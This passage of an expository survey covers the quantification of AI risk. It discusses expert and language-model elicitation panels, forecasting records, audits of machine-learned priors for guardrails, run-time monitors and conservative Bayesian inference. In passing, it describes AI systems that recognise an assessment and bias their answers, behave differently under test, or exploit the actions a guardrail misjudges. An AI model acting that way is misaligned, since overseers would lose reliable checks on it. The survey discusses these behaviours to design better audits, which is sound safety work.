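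Ignoring the reserve has the opposite effect. The analyst divides the other weights by 0.98, which gives 0.612, 0.306 and 0.082, and proceeds as if one of the three models must be true. This is the realizability assumption again, and the panel gave it a 2% chance of being false. It is more honest to report that 2% next to the bound. If the bound holds with 95% probability when one of the three models is true, the panel can vouch for only about 93% overall (0.98 × 0.95).

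The panel could also estimate the harm under unlisted models. If its estimate is 10%, the reserve adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average. Using such estimates lets the guardrail treat familiar and unfamiliar actions differently, but the experts have to predict the behaviour of models they can't describe.

Updating the reserve is just as awkward. Suppose the analyst assumes that unlisted models give each leak-free month a probability of 0.5. After a year without leaks, the reserve's posterior weight falls from 2% to about 0.01%. But none of those records came from a night at high pressure, so an unlisted model that predicts normal behavior at ordinary pressure would have lost no weight. The reserve would shrink because the analyst chose 0.5, even though the danger it represents could be as likely as before.

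Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on probabilistic risk assessment distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, about models and about completeness, meaning whether the analysis has left something out. Its advice on completeness includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action. These measures work when trouble starts small and operators can respond, as with a slow leak, but they come too late if a pipe bursts the first time anyone raises the pressure.

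A risk model that leaves out hazards can still be useful if the analyst is open about the omissions. Jackson and colleagues observe that many current AI risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their results may in effect be lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can justify blocking an action but not allowing one, because the missing scenarios could only add to the risk.

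## Expert and language-model panels on AI risk

Risk models like those Jackson and colleagues discuss need a number for every step between an AI system's abilities and the harm. Few records provide these numbers, so researchers have begun to ask panels of specialists for estimates. Some have also tried panels of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Two groups with different theories

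Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity specialists how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware. The specialists started from professional forecasters' estimate that the group had a 25% chance of success without such help. They then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took on each task. For each of the five, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

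Twenty people received invitations, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, which left five answers for each of the three hardest tasks. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, with private answers before and after a discussion, but allowed only 15 minutes per task. The organisers split the panel into two groups with a similar mix of employers. The final answers were:

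| Fastest human solution | Group A average | Group B average | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 25.5% and 30% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 27% and 45% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 30% and 45% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 33% and 60% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 38% and 75% |

The groups agreed on the easiest task but differed by 34 points on the hardest. Group A argued that many criminals have little technical skill, so a language model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that the puzzles are isolated while real operations are messy, and that few people know how to use a language model well.

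These are two rival world models. In one, success on test problems carries over to real operations, and in the other it mostly doesn't. More benchmarks of the same kind can't show which is right, because both world models are compatible with any score. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that measure how much a language model helps people with realistic tasks. Until somebody runs them, the weight on each world model is a matter of judgment. The average of the five answers to the hardest task is 58%, which is not close to any panelist's answer. A cautious guardrail would keep both world models and use the higher figure.

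It is hard to tell how many of the panel's five answers were independent. After the groups had discussed only the first task, members of group A privately gave 35 to 55% for the second, and members of group B gave 25 to 30%. At the last task, someone in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be chance, but the discussions probably widened it, and the five answers may provide little more information than two independent ones.

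Participants also had trouble with the wording of the question. They asked how well the victim was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the language model could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate at each step because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### Probabilities, counts and damage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. A human panel supplied estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The design called for each expert to give 50 estimates with ranges, covering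 ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. The experts then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and answered again.

The experts' answers varied far more on the numbers of attackers and attempts, and on the damage, than on probabilities. Disagreement about the counts and the damage also grew as the AI system became able to solve harder tasks, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike the other quantities, can't exceed 100%. Even so, disagreement about the counts affects the total more. Two experts who put the chance of success at 40% and 60% differ by a factor of 1.5, while two who expect 100 and 1,000 attackers differ by a factor of ten.

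An expert who disagrees with most of the panel has a reason to give a wider range. To test whether the experts did so, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each person's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly took their disagreement with the group into account. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. Two experts also gave answers that suggest inattention. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and the other gave the same answer at every level of ability.

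To combine the answers, a program repeatedly picks one of the nine experts at random and draws every quantity from that expert's distributions. This averages nine complete opinions with equal weight, so a lone pessimist keeps a ninth of the weight. It also keeps one expert's high estimates together instead of mixing them with another's low ones. However, each expert's distribution for a count or a sum of money stops at a maximum, so the combined distribution gives no probability to anything above the highest of these maximums. If used as a prior, it would permanently rule out worse outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

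### Simulated experts

The nine models together required thousands of estimates, far too many for the human panel. Murray and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answer in the roles of five invented cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of counts and amounts were up to 70% lower.

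These gaps multiply when the model combines the panels' estimates, so the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

The simulated experts were also less uncertain. They differed less from one another, and their distribution for the total risk had no clear pattern as AI ability increased. The human panel's distribution developed an ever longer tail of very high losses. Ranges that are too narrow can lower an estimate of risk even if the best guess stays the same. For counts and amounts, the study used curves with a mean of

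(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest losses are $0, $1 million and $20 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. Murray and colleagues think such narrowing partly explains the odd result that current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage in two of the nine models.

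### Testing estimates that nobody can check

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, consider how to judge the quality of such estimates. One successful attack is compatible with almost any probability of success, so an outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate was accurate. They propose that a reliable estimator must be accurate and calibrated on similar questions with known answers (the idea behind seed questions), and that its estimates must improve as it receives more relevant evidence. Agreement with human panels and sound written reasoning count as further support, but disagreement with a human panel does not disqualify an estimator, because the humans may be wrong.

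For the accuracy test, they used three cybersecurity benchmarks, each with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. Each panel was one language model answering as five experts. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true rates, where 1 would mean that the estimates rise in a straight line with the true rates.

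| Language model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Thirteen of the 15 correlations are above 0.9. Both exceptions belong to Llama-4 Maverick, the only one of the five models that does not reason at length before answering. Excluding Llama-4 Maverick's result on Cybench, the average errors were between 4 and 7.3 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the remaining agents. The BountyBench correlations are inflated because that benchmark mixes three types of task with different success rates. Using only the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79, and the correlation within a single type averaged 0.71.

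For the evidence test, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks. The correlation within task types fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks, and most of it returned when they revealed the agents' names. The panels therefore passed by drawing on what the language models had learned about particular AI systems. The models may have nothing similar to draw on for a hazard that nobody has written about.

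The panels did worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each simulated expert gave a plausible range with every estimate, but these ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. Human specialists' ranges are often too narrow as well, so this doesn't make the simulated panels worse than human ones. But a harm bound needs to allow for how wrong an estimate might be, and a high correlation doesn't show how large that error could be.

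### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 the questions from earlier human studies. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. This agreement with group A is only limited support for GPT-5.1's estimates, because they must also differ from group B's by at least 11 points on average, and nobody knows which group was right.

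On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels again matched the humans better on probabilities than on counts. Both panels also put the ransom below its level without AI help, because most of the simulated experts started from the wrong figure. The question sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 by those who do. The question was about victims who pay, but in their written reasoning, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, and Claude Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

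Rerunning a question with new wording is easier with language models than with a human panel, which is slow and expensive to reconvene. But the ambiguity in this question came to light because the language models disagreed with the human panel. If both had misread the question in the same way, their agreement would have counted as evidence for the estimates.

A third comparison covered how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the two simulated panels agreed with each other but not with the human experts. Both panels had a median of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the experts.

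Five experts simulated by one language model are also not as good as five real ones, because they will tend to leave out the same world models, which pooling can't restore. On the ransomware questions, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points between simulated experts using the same language model, and by 4.8 points when the same simulated expert used different language models. After the panelists saw a summary of one another's arguments, the gap between experts shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. It therefore makes sense to use several language models. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between language models, not by the final spread.

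### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Predictions of AI progress are easier to check than estimates of harm, and many have now come due. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. On AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

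| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

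A poor forecast can still be good enough for a harm bound, which only needs the true world model to have had some weight. If the true model made all four outcomes nearly certain, its weight can't have been much more than the probability that the forecasters gave to all four together. The superforecasters gave a separate probability for each outcome, so this joint probability is unknown. If the outcomes were independent, it would be about 0.00003, which is too small a weight for any guarantee at α = 0.0001. But if one cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress in language models, was behind all four, it could have been as high as 0.023, and a weight that large would limit the chance of losing the true model to about 0.4%.

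Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has repeatedly questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them.

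Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this and other forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for a mathematical result of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who is on the panel, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most predictions. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI companies' revenue to grow more slowly than it did, but they were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

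In another study, reported in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about harm as well as progress. The 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters surveyed thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so by early 2025. An estimate of the risk given that AI has a certain ability is still usable when the ability arrives early, which is a good reason to ask experts about levels of ability, as Murray and colleagues did, rather than calendar years.

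Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described AI overtaking human researchers during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up AI research faster than any of them had expected, and they moved their forecasts earlier. In a 2025 survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for benchmarks was about right. An analyst therefore can't correct these errors by multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor.

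Language models have become strong forecasters. Lu (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that the best models scored better than the human crowd on 464 questions, but clearly worse than expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reported that professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems in May. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

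Questions in a risk model are usually conditional, such as how likely an attack is to succeed if the attacker has a certain AI system. AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers Alexander consulted thought AI forecasters had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. AI forecasters also share humans' weakness at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

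A panel on catastrophic risk could use questions about AI progress as seed questions, but weighting panelists by their answers might not change the panel's conclusions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would have barely changed the average estimate of those risks.

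### A panel of 272 experts on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger panel about harm. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 AI experts divided their probability among five levels of severity for each of 24 types of AI risk over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

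The panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carried on as before. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical precautions, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The figures also can't serve as weights on world models, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps to make a weapon could belong to both categories just mentioned. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they overlapped completely, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%. The thresholds also differ in severity, since a loss of $100 billion is a much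 smaller disaster than a million deaths, and experts may have had different thresholds in mind.

The size of the panel doesn't help much with these problems. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. More experts would narrow the interval without bringing the average any closer to the truth.

### Scarce experts and dependent parameters

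Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field, such as cybersecurity, and a good understanding of AI development. Few people have both. Murray and colleagues' experience with recruitment supports this. They received seven complete sets of answers from 20 invitations in one study, and nine of the 43 experts they approached took part in the other. Forecasters without specialist knowledge might fill some of the gaps, but the workshop participants doubted that such forecasters could judge how much a particular AI ability helps at a particular step of an attack.

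Simulated experts are plentiful, but Jackson and colleagues point out that using them is circular, because the systems estimating the risk are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable language model might recognise that it is part of an assessment and bias its answers. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a model's judgment than a human expert's, even if the model is more accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining human and simulated experts, with humans overseeing the automated estimates.

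The shortage of experts makes it harder to fix the common assumption that a risk model's parameters are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at this kind of work. If it is good, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is bad, 10% of the time. The chance of success at any one step is then 50%, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. But the same ability affects every step, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is really

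0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, at a fixed benchmark level. Asking about every dependence directly would take many more questions, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra estimates could be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, and consider this a strong argument for models with few parameters.

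In the example, it is enough to ask one extra question about how likely the AI system is to be good at this kind of work. The answer is a weight on a world model, and it accounts for all ten dependencies at once.

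## Checking a machine-learned prior against expert judgment

If a machine has learned the prior, as at Level 2 of the guaranteed safe AI framework, the experts only have to test it. They can do this by comparing what the prior predicts with what they would expect to see. They usually can't read the weight it gives each model, because there may be millions of models and the weights may exist only inside a neural network.

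### Comparing predictions with expert ranges

The prior predictive distribution consists of a prior's predictions about observable quantities before any data arrive. An analyst can compute it without being able to read the models, by drawing a model at random according to the prior weights, generating data from that model, and repeating this thousands of times.

To test a learned prior against expert judgment, the analyst chooses observable quantities that bear on the harm. Experts give 90% ranges for them under a procedure such as SHELF or IDEA, without seeing the learned prior's predictions, which could anchor their estimates. The analyst then simulates the same quantities from the learned prior and investigates any large disagreement.

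Suppose a network has learned a prior for water mains from national pipe records. It gives the sound pipe a weight of 0.75, the corroded pipe 0.249 and the weak joint 0.001. If each main is independent of the others, the comparison might look like this:

| Question | Experts' 90% range | Learned prior's 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 similar mains, how many would go a month without leaks at ordinary pressure? | 50 to 75 | 57 to 73 |
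| Of 100 similar mains, how many have a weak joint? | 3 to 30 | 0 to 1 |
| Of 1,000 similar mains, how many would burst in a night at high pressure? | 15 to 120 | 2 to 10 |

The learned prior does well on leaks, but so would any prior with the same weight on corrosion, because the sound pipe and the weak joint behave alike at ordinary pressure. An analyst who asked only about leaks would have approved the learned prior. Asking about joints reveals the problem, since the prior assigns only a 0.015% probability to finding three or more weak joints.

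Either the machine or the inspector could be wrong. The national records may list bursts without saying which part failed, in which case the machine never learned about joints. Or the inspector may dig up only mains that have already caused trouble, which would make weak joints seem more common to her than they are. The town could dig up 20 mains chosen at random. If the inspector is right that 20% have a weak joint, there is a 99% chance of finding at least one, compared with 2% if the machine is right. Finding at least one would favour the inspector by about 50 to 1, and finding none would favour the machine by about 85 to 1.

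### Prior predictive checks

Statisticians already use this kind of simulation, called a prior predictive check, on priors that people have written. It can show that a broad prior, which may look cautious, makes absurd predictions. In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) estimated fine-particle air pollution around the world from satellite data and 2,980 ground monitors. When they used vague priors of a kind that people sometimes recommend, the simulated pollution levels were impossible. Narrower priors, centred on the assumption that the satellite data are roughly right, gave more plausible results, although they could still produce readings above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre.

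Gabry and colleagues recommend that a prior give some probability to extreme but plausible data and none to completely implausible data. A guardrail needs a prior that allows for extremes, but permanently ruling out implausible data is risky, since people may call something implausible only because they haven't seen it.

*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends using domain expertise to set thresholds for extreme values before simulating data from the prior. Modelers usually worry that too much of the simulated data will lie beyond these thresholds. Someone auditing a guardrail should also worry if too little does, as when simulations from a prior for old water mains almost never include a burst.

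The choice of quantities is still a matter of judgment, and it matters because the table would have been reassuring without its last two rows. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is "no general way to choose which checks one should perform" on a fitted model, and the same difficulty arises before fitting.

### How much credence is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how much credence a human-made model needs, but the harm bound suggests an answer. To keep the chance of losing the true model below δ, the plausible set needs

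P(i*) > α / δ

Any of the human-made models might be the true one, so the learned prior has to give each of them a probability above the threshold, which is 0.002 when α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05. It gives the weak-joint model only 0.001, so the guarantee would be 90% instead of 95%. The engineers could retrain the network or reduce α to just under 0.00005. The smaller α would roughly double the maximum size of the plausible set, from about 6,900 models to 13,900 if the top posterior is 0.5.

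The same threshold works for a network that has already learned from data. Its current weights can serve as the prior for its later observations, so the test applies to the weights it has when the guardrail is switched on.

An auditor could estimate those weights with a generative flow network, one of the methods that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. Engineers train the network to draw theories at random in proportion to their posterior weights, so the auditor could count how often the weak-joint theory appears. In 20,000 draws, a theory with a weight of 0.002 would appear about 40 times and one with a weight of 0.001 about 20 times, which is enough to tell them apart. The auditor would have to recognise the theory even if it appeared in unfamiliar notation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error, which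 should help.

The network may also split the weight among many versions of the same idea. Each version has to pass, so 20 weak-joint models with different alarm rates need a total weight of at least 0.04. Under the ratio test, any positive weight is enough, so the audit only has to show that the right version has some weight.

### Testing the prior against data

Data can test a prior as well as update it. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The data may be surprising under every model considered, in which case changing the prior weights won't help. Or there may be a prior-data conflict, where some model explains the data well but has little or no prior weight. Evans and Moshonov recommend checking whether the models fail before checking the prior.

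One test for conflict between the prior and the data starts by reducing the data to a summary that keeps all the information about which model is right. The next step is to calculate the probability, under the prior, of a summary no more probable than the one observed. If this tail probability is tiny, the prior and the data conflict.

In one example, the prior is over a proportion, with a mean of 20% and most of its weight below 50%. It could represent the inspector's beliefs about the share of mains with a weak joint. If nine out of ten mains have one, the tail probability is about 0.0001, a clear conflict with the prior. If only one out of ten does, there is no reason for suspicion, because that is the most probable result under this prior.

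A check that needs only simulated data can be run on a learned world model even if nobody can write down the model's likelihood. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) develops such checks.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a prior is good enough for a harm bound. Evans and Moshonov show that in the proportion example, a uniform prior passes whatever the data are. Similarly, a prior spread over a million models may never conflict with the data while giving the true model far too little weight. The test also can't detect errors that the data don't bear on. Swapping the weights that the learned prior gives the sound pipe and the weak joint would leave the probability of a month without leaks at 65% and the tail probability unchanged.

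One remedy for a prior that conflicts with the data is to spread it out. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) checks an expert's prior for such conflict, finds none, and explains how the prior could have been replaced with a weaker one if it had failed. If a guardrail's prior is replaced this way, the guarantees can cover only data that played no part in the replacement.

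### Priors drawn from language models

Language models are trained on much of the scientific literature and can state a prior when prompted, so they are a convenient test case for machine-learned priors. Most studies so far have elicited single quantities or the parameters of small statistical models, rather than weights on whole world models.

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked language models questions that earlier researchers had asked six psychologists. Most of the models gave priors for typical effects in psychology centred on small effects of 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4's were centred on 0.5. The models' priors on correlations had little in common with the experts'. Telling a model to act as an expert in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference. The researchers also asked the models for priors on December weather in 25 cities. Many of these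 conflicted so badly with the records that a simple statistical model predicted the weather better after two observations, the minimum it needed.

Later studies compared the priors with data that the models were unlikely to have seen. For *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) created 178 questions by randomly filtering public datasets, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Across six models, a prior was worth only about five real observations, though even that can be useful when data are scarce. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) combined a language model's answers to 100 versions of a prompt into a prior for detecting urinary infections in people with dementia. On private data, their system reached good accuracy more than six months earlier with this prior than with an uninformative one.

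The most careful comparison, Zou and Liu's *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), is less encouraging. It compared language-model priors with the best standard statistical priors on 18 problems chosen by a fixed rule. With 20 observations, the language model's prior clearly improved predictions on six problems and made them more than 5% worse on four. The paper also tested three problems written from known formulas, including one for the pressure drop along a pipe. On these, the model got the direction of every real effect right and gave irrelevant variables no effect, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. A guardrail needs accurate sizes because it compares a probability with a threshold.

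The models' stated uncertainty is less reliable than their estimates. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. A model's confidence in its own priors is also not a reliable guide to which prior is better. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton et al., 2025) had three models each propose a narrow and a wide set of priors for heart disease. All three expressed more confidence in the narrow set, but for two of them that set agreed less well with the data than the wide one.

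If the analyst has enough questions with known answers, overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions to measure how large the errors were compared with the stated ranges, then widened the ranges for the remaining questions accordingly. This brought most of them close to 95% coverage. The correction relies on the new questions being like the old ones, which is doubtful for a kind of accident that has never happened.

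Asking several language models doesn't provide independent checks. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.89 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from different companies, and that averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error arose because the models reported how each variable relates to the outcome on its own instead of with the other variables held fixed. Experts' agreement with a machine can also be partly circular. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that the directions of the effects in its priors came partly from the researchers' own prompts.

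Auditors face a further problem: the prior elicited from a language model may not be the one it uses. Capstick and colleagues also had language models make predictions directly and worked out the prior those predictions implied. This implied prior differed from the elicited one, and the models followed Bayes' rule only inconsistently when they received data. An audit should therefore test the predictions that the guardrail will use.

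Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, infer a language model's prior from its behaviour. They chain the model's inferences so that each answer helps to produce the next question, and after enough rounds the answers follow the model's prior. GPT-4's priors for everyday quantities broadly resembled people's, which is reassuring only where people's priors are good.

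### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose 1% of a learned prior's answers are badly wrong. The chance that 300 randomly drawn questions reveal none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 answers are acceptable, the auditor can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of answers are bad. If one answer is bad, the auditor needs about 470 questions to reach the same conclusion. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions without a bad answer, far more than a panel of experts could handle.

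The auditor also has to know which answers are bad. Expert ranges are a poor standard for this, because even perfectly accurate answers would fall outside about 30 of 300 well-calibrated 90% ranges. If the ranges contain the truth only half the time, as on some real panels, about 150 accurate answers would fall outside them. The count of 300 makes sense only for questions with known answers, or for errors so large that no reasonable expert would defend them.

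A more serious problem is that an AI agent looking for a profitable action will tend to find dangerous ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates, since the guardrail blocks those it judges correctly. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is bad. The prior then has a 74% chance of passing an audit of 300 randomly chosen questions, but an agent that can search through 5,000 independent actions has a 99% chance of finding at least one the guardrail misjudges. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a related worry about testing in general, that a system might detect features peculiar to the test and behave differently there.

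A limited set of questions cannot fully determine a large prior. With 1,000 models and 300 questions about probabilities, there are at least 699 independent ways to shift the weights without changing any answer. Some of those shifts could change the estimated risk of an action that nobody asked about. It makes sense to focus most of the questions on actions the guardrail will have to judge, and to let people who are trying to break the guardrail choose some of the questions.

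### When experts and machine disagree

A machine can find patterns in millions of records that experts miss, but it can also miss things that nobody recorded. Automatically trusting either one is risky, and so is using a simple rule to choose between them. Zou and Liu tested a rule that accepted a language model's prior if it was closer than a neutral prior to a rough estimate from the data. On one problem, the rule always accepted a prior that made predictions 17.5% worse. Mixing the two priors and letting the data adjust their weights worked better. The mixture was at most 7.5% worse than the best option, compared with 13.9% for the rule.

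A harm bound gives another reason to mix the two priors. As with a panel of experts, equal averaging preserves a warning that appears in only one of them. For the weak joint, averaging the machine's 0.001 with the inspector's 0.20 gives about 0.10. At α = 0.0001, this lowers the limit from 10% under the machine's prior alone to 0.1%.

### Monitoring at run time

An audit tests the prior before use, but the world can change afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety tests. They want the important parts of a world model to be open to auditing or monitoring while the system runs. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA includes tools that would check whether new observations fit the mathematical model of the environment and alert people to anomalies that might affect safety.

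One way to do this is to keep a score for each model that the guardrail relies on. The score starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by

q(z) / p(z)

where p(z) is the probability that the model gave to the observation and q(z) is the probability that a chosen rival gave. By Ville's inequality, if the model is right, the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore run indefinitely without many false alarms.

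Suppose the sound-pipe model predicts a flow alarm on 12% of days, and the alarm starts going off on half of them. A monitor that compares this model with one predicting 50% would typically reach a likelihood ratio of 20 against it in about a week. But if the true rate is 10%, as for the main with a weak but well-sealed joint, the monitor would need about 1,500 days, even if the alternative model predicted exactly 10%. The guardrail would have dropped the weak-joint model long before then.

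A monitor also needs a safe response when its score gets too high, such as returning the main to ordinary pressure and calling an engineer. This works if the joint leaks before it fails. But if the joint gives way without warning on the first night at high pressure, the burst is the first observation that doesn't fit the model, and the response comes too late to prevent it.

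## Guarantees from partly stated priors

Auditing and monitoring both start from a complete prior, with a weight for every model, but experts can rarely justify one. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a valve fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but no grounds for choosing a particular curve for the prior. That choice alone can change the probability of a rare failure eightfold. She could instead state only the 90% claim, and the analyst would then report the least favourable result among all the priors that agree with it.

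### Conservative Bayesian inference

Software engineers call this method conservative Bayesian inference. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for safety-critical programs, which may never fail in testing. A test record without failures is weak evidence of how rare failures are, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

Suppose the town fits its main with a relief valve. Let X be the unknown probability that the valve fails to open when needed. The engineer gives a probability of θ that X is at most ε, and says nothing else about X. The valve then passes n independent tests, which happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ if X equals x. The town wants to claim that X is at most p, where p is larger than ε.

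To find the worst prior, imagine an opponent who may put the weight anywhere that the engineer's statement allows. The weight θ has to support the claim. The opponent puts all of it at ε, because a valve that fails that often is the least likely to pass the tests. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, can go anywhere above ε. Between ε and p it would support the claim, so the opponent puts it just above p, where the claim is false but the valve has the best chance of passing. Bayes' rule then gives

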